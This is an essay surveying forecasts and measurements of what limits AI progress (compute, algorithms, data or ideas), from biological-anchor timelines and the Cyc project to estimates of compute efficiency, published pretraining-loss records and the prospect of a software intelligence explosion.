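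Cotra also considered other "biological anchors", including the computation in a single human lifetime and all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed over the course of evolution. Nematode worms account for so much of the evolutionary total that she could ignore every other animal. According to Epoch AI, she divided 90 percent of her probability among the anchors and assigned 10 percent to the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how quickly developers' spending would grow, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

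The median now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, and so foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, while later estimates put the rate at about 3. Over ten years, efficiency would grow 14-fold at her rate and 59,000-fold at the later one. She had taken her figure mainly from one study of image recognition, reduced it to be cautious, and said she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. When another analyst put newer estimates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

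The most careful forecast based on compute went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithms. This doesn't refute the approach, since the model included algorithms as a factor and gave a plausible answer once someone corrected the estimate for them. But it shows that the forecast date depended little on estimates of the brain's computation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge. Moravec and Cotra could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two, and the brain provides little evidence about them because evolution built it by a completely different process.

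He compared the method to a forecast based on electricity. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. We know that chips and brains use energy in very different ways, so we don't expect the totals to match. He thought we wouldn't expect the amounts of computation to match either if we understood how each uses it.

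Yudkowsky also tested the model against history. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two or three years, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to do anything AI did in 2021, given about fifty times the compute. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers. A smooth rate of improvement doesn't distinguish advances that reduce the compute a task needs from those that make the task possible in the first place.

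Yudkowsky's comparison of compute with electricity goes too far. By 2020 researchers had measured how a language model's loss falls as training compute rises, but no similar law relates intelligence to watts. Once a method exists and improves predictably, its compute requirements are worth estimating. Yudkowsky's criticism is much stronger against Moravec's 1988 estimate, because no such method existed then.

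His own expectations were partly right. He thought human-level AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because current methods succeeded early or because researchers found a different route in the meantime. Alexander, writing in 2026, credits him for the earlier date but notes that no new route had replaced deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Cotra extrapolated from the predecessors of the systems that now prove major theorems.

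### Cyc and the shortage of facts

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought the bottleneck was knowledge. Feigenbaum had helped create expert systems, programs that gave advice on subjects such as infections by applying hundreds of rules collected from specialists. These programs were competent only within their subject. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that intelligent behaviour comes mainly from knowing a great deal. When its specialist rules run out, a machine needs to fall back on general knowledge, such as that people sleep at night or that a dead patient doesn't need a prescription.

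They planned to give a machine this knowledge in stages, starting with a broad base of common sense that people would enter by hand. They thought this step was unavoidable because a mind learns at the edge of what it already knows, and a program with almost no knowledge can't make sense of a newspaper. Once the program had enough knowledge, it could learn faster by reading. Eventually it would run out of human knowledge to learn and have to make its own discoveries.

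Lenat had started the project, called Cyc, in 1984. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million entries, nearly a hundred times as many, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. It had some commercial uses, but it never became able to teach itself by reading.

Cyc is one of the clearest tests in the history of AI, because its builders got far more of the input they had asked for and still didn't get the result. Language models have since shown that people didn't have to enter the basics by hand, because a network that starts with random parameters and no common sense can learn them from raw text. Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been right that a capable mind needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge, but the scarce thing was a practical way to acquire it, which took a learning algorithm and a great deal of compute.

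### Running out of text

The modern version of their view is that AI is short of good training data. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text could train a network of 15 trillion parameters:

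6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

This is about fifty times the compute of Grok 4. But developers often use many more than 20 tokens per parameter, and much of the text is of poor quality, so they could run short of good text well before that.

So far, a shortage of text hasn't stopped progress. One reason is that developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This turns compute into training data if something can check the answers. Proof checkers and software tests do this cheaply, which may be why AI has advanced so far in mathematics and programming. For work such as designing a useful experiment, good feedback is slow and expensive to get, so the old shortage of knowledge persists as a shortage of feedback.

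### Deutsch and the missing theory

David Deutsch thinks researchers lack a theory of general intelligence. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, that nobody knows how this ability works, and that finding out is a task for philosophy more than for computer science. He compared hoping for general intelligence without that understanding to hoping that skyscrapers will fly if we build them tall enough.

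Deutsch has an unusual standard for creativity. Patel described to him a cat that jumps from a countertop onto a door handle, something it has never seen another cat do, and asked whether the cat had formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch thought it had not. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit has never seen that particular pattern of trees either, but its genes contain a program sophisticated enough to deal with new surroundings, and another wolf in the same place would do the same thing. Telling a scary story around a campfire takes a much less sophisticated program, but he counts it as creative, and as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

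By that standard, later developments challenge Deutsch's view. Language models tell stories, and PSI's system produced an argument that experts could read and learn from, without a philosophical breakthrough coming first. Deutsch could reply that the models are recombining explanations that people created, much as the wolf acts on knowledge in its genes. This is hard to rule out, but a new proof of a conjecture that people had failed to prove for 17 years is some evidence against it. His view would be easier to assess if he named an achievement that would convince him. The record so far supports the weaker claim that nobody has a good theory of how explanations are created, but it doesn't show that engineers must wait for one.

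### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, also thinks that an algorithm is missing, but he expects it to be fairly simple. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and that the instructions for building a whole brain fit in a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design, without modification. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that their developers are making up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

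*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that existing hardware is probably good enough, giving a 75 percent chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a mind as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann's at human speed. It starts with Carlsmith's mechanistic method and uses values near the low end, which give at most 10^14 FLOP/s. It then argues that a machine would need much less, because it could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Similarly, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to emulate perfectly a Super Nintendo that ran at about 3 megahertz, while less accurate emulators had worked on 25-megahertz PCs.

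Byrnes later extended the claim to training, which he expects to take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. For a model on the scale of GPT-4, that would be about 10^22 FLOP, or three years on one graphics card running at 10^14 FLOP/s. If he is right, compute has not been scarce for some time, and the first group to find the algorithm will have far more compute than it needs. He guesses that someone will find the algorithm in 5 to 25 years.

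Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could have gone undiscovered. He points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. (A proof found with the help of AI arrived in November 2026.) But an algorithm with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. The central ideas behind language models are simple too, and researchers needed years to turn them into a useful system. His low figure also depends on nobody having missed a part of what neurons do that takes a lot of computation.

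*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that language models will never start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That makes Byrnes's claim easier to test than Deutsch's. No AI system has done this, but they have come closer. Agents ported Bun's half a million lines of code in 11 days, although Sumner chose the project, set the rules and stepped in when the process went wrong. No brain-like algorithm can yet compete with language models, so the positive half of Byrnes's prediction still rests on the example of the brain.

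### Sutskever and the return to research

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped start the era of scaling, but in a November 2025 interview with Patel he said it was over. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Scaling had suited companies because it was a low-risk investment. They could buy more compute and data and be fairly sure of getting a better model, whereas nobody can be sure that researchers will have a good idea. As a result, he thought, everyone did the same thing, and there were now "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

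He argued from the history of the field that good ideas don't need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two GPUs. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he said were equivalent to about two current ones. In the 1990s, people had good ideas but couldn't run them at a large enough scale to convince anyone. So he thinks compute was once scarce for research and no longer is, though more of it still helps a company build the best product.

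Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at increasing scales. A laboratory with fifty promising ideas might need a lot of compute to find the next transformer among them. Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, answered that its rivals spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. This explains why his company can compete, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If ideas that work on a small scale often fail on a large one, testing them takes compute, and researchers without enough of it can seem to lack good ideas.

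He thinks AI systems lack the ability to generalise as well as people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for those. He concludes that people have a better learning algorithm, but allows that neurons might do more computing than we think, in which case hardware would be part of the answer.

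Two days after The Decoder first reported on the interview, its article *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary and is already* (2025) added Sutskever's clarification that scaling would keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. The advances of 2026 fit this view but can't confirm it. His doubt that a hundred times the scale would transform everything is easier to disprove, and it looks weaker now that AI has settled famous open problems. His point about learning from few examples has held up better, since models still train on thousands of times more words than a person encounters in a lifetime.

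### What do researchers in general expect?

Surveys suggest that most researchers think more compute and data would not be enough. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether existing techniques, given all the compute and data that could become available this century, would solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17 percent agreed among the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the main venues. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' belief in scaling, guessing that 47 percent would agree.

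For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 people, mostly academics, the broader question of whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Seventy-six percent said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

Neither sample is neutral. Academics rarely have access to the largest computers, and their careers depend on there being new ideas to find, while companies that have spent billions on data centres have the opposite incentive. Researchers' expectations also change quickly. AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey they gave this a 50 percent chance by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. Answers from 2022 or early 2025 are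 therefore a poor guide to what the same people would say after the proofs of 2026.

The phrase "existing techniques" is also ambiguous. Someone who rejected them in 2022 probably had in mind a network that predicts text, but today's systems also learn by reinforcement and work through a problem at length before answering. The sceptics of 2022 were right that scaling would need help if these methods count as new ideas, but probably wrong if they count as more ways to use compute. The surveys didn't ask respondents how they would classify such methods.

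## What do measurements of AI progress say about the bottleneck?

Chess is the easiest place to compare better hardware with better algorithms, because old programs still run on new computers and modern programs can run on old ones. The Elo rating system also puts all players on one scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent of the points in a match.

In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM had built with hundreds of special chess chips. Michael Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that the modern program Stockfish would play at the same level on a 100-megahertz desktop computer from 1994. He also estimated that better programs had improved play as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, or about ten years of hardware progress. So by his estimate, ordinary computers were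 fast enough to beat Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, but they lacked the program. Hippke later ran Rebel, a program from the 1990s, on modern hardware. It gained hundreds of rating points but stayed far behind modern programs.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Grace's evidence was noisy, but it suggested that faster hardware accounted for about half of that gain. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields to computing power.

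Such shares are less precise than they sound, because the gain from better hardware depends on the software, and vice versa. Hippke noticed that chess programs built around neural networks lose more playing strength on slow machines than older kinds do. In an invented example, an old program on an old machine has a rating of 2,000 points. A new machine alone adds 500 points and a new program alone also adds 500, but the two together add 1,200. Either order of counting is valid, but counting the new machine first credits it with 500 of the 1,200 points, or 42 percent, while counting it second credits it with 700, or 58 percent.

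### Compute-efficiency gains

The chess experiment doesn't apply directly to language models, because an old model on a new chip gives the same answers faster. A developer usually has to train a new model to gain anything besides speed from more compute. Researchers therefore ask how much training compute a better method saves.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company knows how its 2025 methods improved with compute, and works out that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The *compute-efficiency gain* is the ratio between what the old methods would have needed and what the new ones used:

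10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

The company's progress was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. A factor of 3 came from more compute and a factor of 3.3 from better methods, so the two contributed about equally. The new model's *effective compute* is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to match it, here 10^26 FLOP.

"Better methods" covers everything except the amount of compute, including better training data. Many researchers call all of this algorithmic progress, which makes it easy to mistake an improvement in data for a new algorithm.

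The calculation also assumes that the old methods would eventually have reached the new level. If they never would have, the gain has no finite value. Compute-efficiency gains are therefore good evidence about what is scarce, but they can't show whether today's methods are missing something.

### Estimates for language models

The best-known early estimate is in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). Using more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a formula that predicts performance from a model's size, data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. This means efficiency rose by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. But developers' use of compute grew even faster, and the team attributed 60 to 95 percent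 of the improvement in performance to it.

Most later estimates of the gain are several times a year, though some are much higher. In a 2026 review of these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter, the error bars ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The reviewer's best guess was 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The guess is higher than most published figures partly because it includes training after pretraining. It is a personal judgement that the reviewer said might change from one day to the next.

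The gains multiply, so the range widens with each year. Over five years, a gain of 2 times a year becomes 32 times, 10 times a year becomes 100,000 times, and 50 times a year becomes more than 300 million times.

Epoch AI estimates a smaller gain, of 2 to 5 times a year, from a single comparison. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

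### Why the estimates are so uncertain

All the estimates in the review come from observing models that companies had already built. These estimates require each model's release date, training compute and ability, but companies often keep the compute secret. Ability is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly everything right on a test, which then can't distinguish a good model from a better one.

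One way to measure progress is to choose a level of ability and find the least compute that reached it each year. Each level has only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the result enormously. The method has produced estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, and even by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, which nobody takes seriously. Epoch AI relies on the middle of the estimates instead.

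The other approach fits a statistical model to all the data at once, so the answer depends on the model's assumptions. Some laboratories plainly have better methods than others at any given time, but an earlier paper by the reviewer assumed that all their methods were equally good. If an unusually efficient laboratory released many of the later AI models in the data, the calculation could count that laboratory's efficiency as general progress. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

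Benchmark scores can also mislead, because developers sometimes train a model to do well on a particular benchmark and the improvement doesn't always carry over to real work. Epoch AI treats this as a reason to be slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress. This seems a stronger reason to doubt that one number can describe progress in everything from multiple-choice exams to designing experiments.

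An experiment can avoid many of these problems because the researchers know exactly how much compute they used and can change one thing at a time. But most experiments are limited in scale, since few people outside the leading companies can afford to train anything close to a modern model.

### Improvements that need bigger computers

If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it would have grown about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't differ enough to make this easy to believe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, looks for where such large gains could have come from.

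"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" compares small models trained with and without particular innovations. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Based on other research, the paper estimates that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of 10, so the total gain was less than 100-fold. But Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold over those years.

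The missing factor seemed to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained an older type of network, the LSTM, and a modern transformer with different amounts of compute, and compared how well each predicted text. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. With no change in design, the transformer went from 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

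This is a *scale-dependent improvement*, a new method whose compute-efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. Between the two measurements, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If this continued for eight more tenfold steps above 10^15 FLOP, the advantage at 10^23 FLOP would be

6.3 × 2.6^8 ≈ 13,000

Epoch AI puts the figure at over 20,000, using the full set of measurements. With a more careful calculation, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 6,930 over the whole period, or a factor of 2.23 a year. Most of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla finding that developers should use more of their compute for data and less for model size. Most other innovations helped by about the same small factor at every scale.

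The older estimates could therefore reflect a few good ideas that became more valuable as companies built bigger computers, rather than the steady stream of better algorithms they seemed to show. A laboratory that had discovered the transformer but never got beyond 10^15 FLOP would have measured a sixfold improvement. Sutskever's claim that good ideas don't need the largest computers looks weaker as a result, because even if two GPUs are enough to find an idea, they may not be enough to measure how good it is.

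However, the result at 10^23 FLOP is extrapolated from experiments that used only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs. It is also sensitive to small changes in the trend. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by 2.2 instead of 2.6, the advantage at 10^23 FLOP would be about 3,500 instead of 13,000. The experiments leave out improvements in data and in training after pretraining.

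Scale dependence matters much less over a single year. In Davidson's example, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods but only the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at the old scale is a factor of 2.5. The full gain was a factor of 3.3, so most of it did not depend on the bigger training run. But over a decade in which training compute grows by many orders of magnitude, the two measurements can differ completely.

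### Better data or better designs?

Gundlach and colleagues left out data, which may have been the larger source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly compared the effects of better data and better training methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building a language model, which covered the network's design, how to adjust its parameters, and other details of training. The recipes ranged from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo-2, a model whose developers publish their methods. Patel and Han then trained models that combined recipes and datasets from different years, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model.

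The researchers evaluated models with OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. They didn't use pretraining loss because it would have favored models whose training data resembled the text used to measure it. Scores on tests like these are noisy, so they repeated training runs with different random starting points.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, and six years of better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two hardly depended on each other, since adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than any of the main estimates above, perhaps because Patel and Han used only public methods, small models and pretraining.

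The older dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and developers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Much of the "data" gain therefore came from better algorithms for choosing text, along with the compute to run them. Some came from having more text, and so more knowledge to learn from. Patel and Han's experiment shows the combination was very valuable, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributed.

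A dataset of 9 billion tokens would also have limited the benefit of better hardware. According to the scaling law, a network of any size that trained on it would have between four and six and a half times as much loss from limited data as Chinchilla, depending on which version of the formula one uses. (Going through the text several times would help, but only up to a point.)

Patel and Han warned against concluding that designs matter less than data. Training a very large model can fail in ways that never affect a small one. The numbers that guide training can grow out of control, or thousands of chips can sit idle waiting for memory. They argued that much research on design has mainly aimed to let developers use more compute at all. Experiments on small models can't measure the value of that research, because small models don't need most of it.

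Data quality may also matter less for large models. A small network has limited capacity, so training on bad text harms its performance more. A large one may do better with a huge, messy dataset than with a small, clean one repeated dozens of times. Patel and Han's largest training runs used about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's compute, so the 12-fold gain could be quite different for frontier models. They also didn't test synthetic data, text that other models generate for training.

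Synthetic data and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can make efficiency gains look enormous. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. But DistilBERT needed so little compute only because it learned from BERT, and the 3 percent doesn't include the compute used to train BERT.

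### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss records

Outsiders had no good record of how the leading companies' pretraining had improved until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence. He suggested pretraining loss as a common measure of progress, partly so that companies could agree on safety limits.

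OpenAI reported the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the reported loss is the average over every token in the test. A probability of 40 percent for the right token gives a loss of 0.92, and 47 percent gives 0.76.

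OpenAI tested 13 models on internal code that it had kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Recent models have gone below 0.8, and one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

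Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, underestimated improvements in algorithms in her 2020 forecast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If developers had only kept increasing compute by the same factor each year, the scaling law would have predicted that the decline would gradually slow.

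The sevenfold figure depends partly on how slow earlier progress was. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better than either. The loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. A straight line through the earlier years therefore averages one quick improvement with a long period of little change.

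Anthropic published its own record, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), on 4 December. It showed that Claude's loss had also fallen over time, but the two companies' numbers are not comparable because each used its own data and units.

Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a large part of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models. Even so, some frontier models of 2026 used less than a fifth of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Grok 4 used in 2025. This is strong evidence that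 the size of a training run doesn't determine how good a model is. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because Anthropic believes that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do.

### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

The obvious explanation for the recent models' improvement is that OpenAI used more compute, but the published graph can't confirm this because it plots loss against dates. Raschka said he would love to see the same graph with training FLOP on the x-axis. It would show whether the recent models lie on the old scaling curve, so that compute explains their improvement, or below it, so that better methods must have helped.

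A second explanation is that several years of ordinary research paid off at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud as the result of two years of research. Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before that. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all the improvements it had found in the meantime and use computing power that was already available. The user gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks any more exciting explanation should have to beat it. That seems right, because this explanation fits both the standstill and the sudden fall without requiring a new kind of algorithm or a much faster rate of discovery.

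AI systems may also have sped up the research. They help with it now, but the loss record doesn't show whether a person or an AI system found a given idea. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think one has already happened. METR's study of research at Anthropic is more direct evidence on whether AI systems have sped up research.

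Finally, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. He also reports a concern about *tokenizers*, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 9,000. Its average loss per token is 0.9 if the tokenizer divides the file into 10,000 tokens, but 1.0 if it divides the file into 9,000 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, some of the standstill after GPT-4 could be an illusion. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

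The test data could also affect the results. If the held-out code includes code that recent models wrote, it might be unusually easy for later models to predict. A second test on old books or newspapers would help show whether this happened.

Even if the measurements are perfect, nobody can convert them into a compute-efficiency gain without knowing the lowest loss that any model could reach. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Consider a fall from 0.90 to 0.76. If the floor is 0.50, the reducible loss has dropped from 0.40 to 0.26, which by the corrected scaling law would take about 11 times the effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, it has dropped from 0.25 to 0.11, which would take about 95 times. (The constants come from general text,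 not from OpenAI's code, so these numbers only show how much the floor matters.)

### Similar loss, very different ability

Pretraining loss also misses a large part of recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison that Kaplan made between OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score:

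| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were also nearly equal at predicting text, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

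GPT-4.5 is the more informative case for the hardware argument. OpenAI made it larger, and it predicted text better than the other three models. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so the better pretraining seems to have helped. But o3 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with worse pretraining. At that time, a company that could pay for only one kind of improvement would have done better to choose more training after pretraining.

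o3's advantage still depended partly on hardware, because reinforcement learning takes compute and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more of it to work through each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when these models appeared, but that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. The fourth, a programming benchmark, allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves models at the kinds of work they are trained on.

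In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress pretraining loss leaves out, using open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ability rose over time 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code or on web text. So about half of the progress in these models would have continued even if pretraining had not improved. He wasn't sure that the figure would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

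### What each study could separate

The estimates disagree partly because they divide progress in different places:

| Evidence | What varied | What it could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess comparisons | The program and the machine | Credit for gains that need both |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute, methods and data, as they changed over time | Better algorithms from better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The network's design and the compute, up to 10^18 FLOP | The effects of data and later training |
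| Patel and Han | The training recipe and the dataset, up to 10^19 FLOP | New knowledge from better ways of choosing text |
| OpenAI's loss record | Everything that OpenAI changed between models | Compute from data and algorithms |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Later training and time to think | Better training methods from the compute they used |

Gundlach and colleagues traced most progress to changes in design and scale, while Patel and Han traced most of it to data. Both findings can be right if a new design mattered most before 2019 and better data mattered most afterwards. The largest gain in the first experiment came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The second experiment doesn't cover that switch, because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

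Compute was clearly scarce for much of this period. Ho and colleagues credited growth in compute with most of the improvement up to 2023, and the transformer would have helped far less without it. The evidence since then points more towards algorithms and data as the bottleneck. OpenAI's models improved greatly from 2023 to 2025 with hardly any change in pretraining loss, and Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs smaller than some from the year before.

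None of these studies measured what hardware alone can do at the frontier. A direct test would train a 2019 design on 2019 data with 2026 compute and compare the result with a current model. This would take up a large part of a company's computing budget and probably produce a model that nobody wanted to use.

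## If AI systems did the research, would compute hold them back?

The opposite experiment would keep compute fixed and greatly increase the amount of research thinking, and AI companies may soon run something close to it. Once AI systems can do a researcher's job, a company can run thousands of copies on chips it already owns. It can't add chips nearly as fast, because that takes new factories and power stations. If progress then stalled, compute was probably the limit, but if progress accelerated, the field had been short of ideas rather than hardware. People in the field call the second outcome a *software intelligence explosion*, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers.

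A stall would be harder to interpret than a boom, because the easy ideas might have run out, in which case more chips might not have helped much either. The AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage of compute could limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments they can do.

### How well can thinking replace compute?

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero. A household that can heat with either gas or electricity will switch when one gets cheaper, so the elasticity between the two is high. In AI research, the elasticity between researchers and compute is somewhere in between. Researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but they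 eventually need compute to test whether an idea works.

The standard formula for two inputs, here compute *K* and thinking *L*, is

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is the total research effort, σ is the elasticity, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use K^γ × L^(1 − γ) instead.

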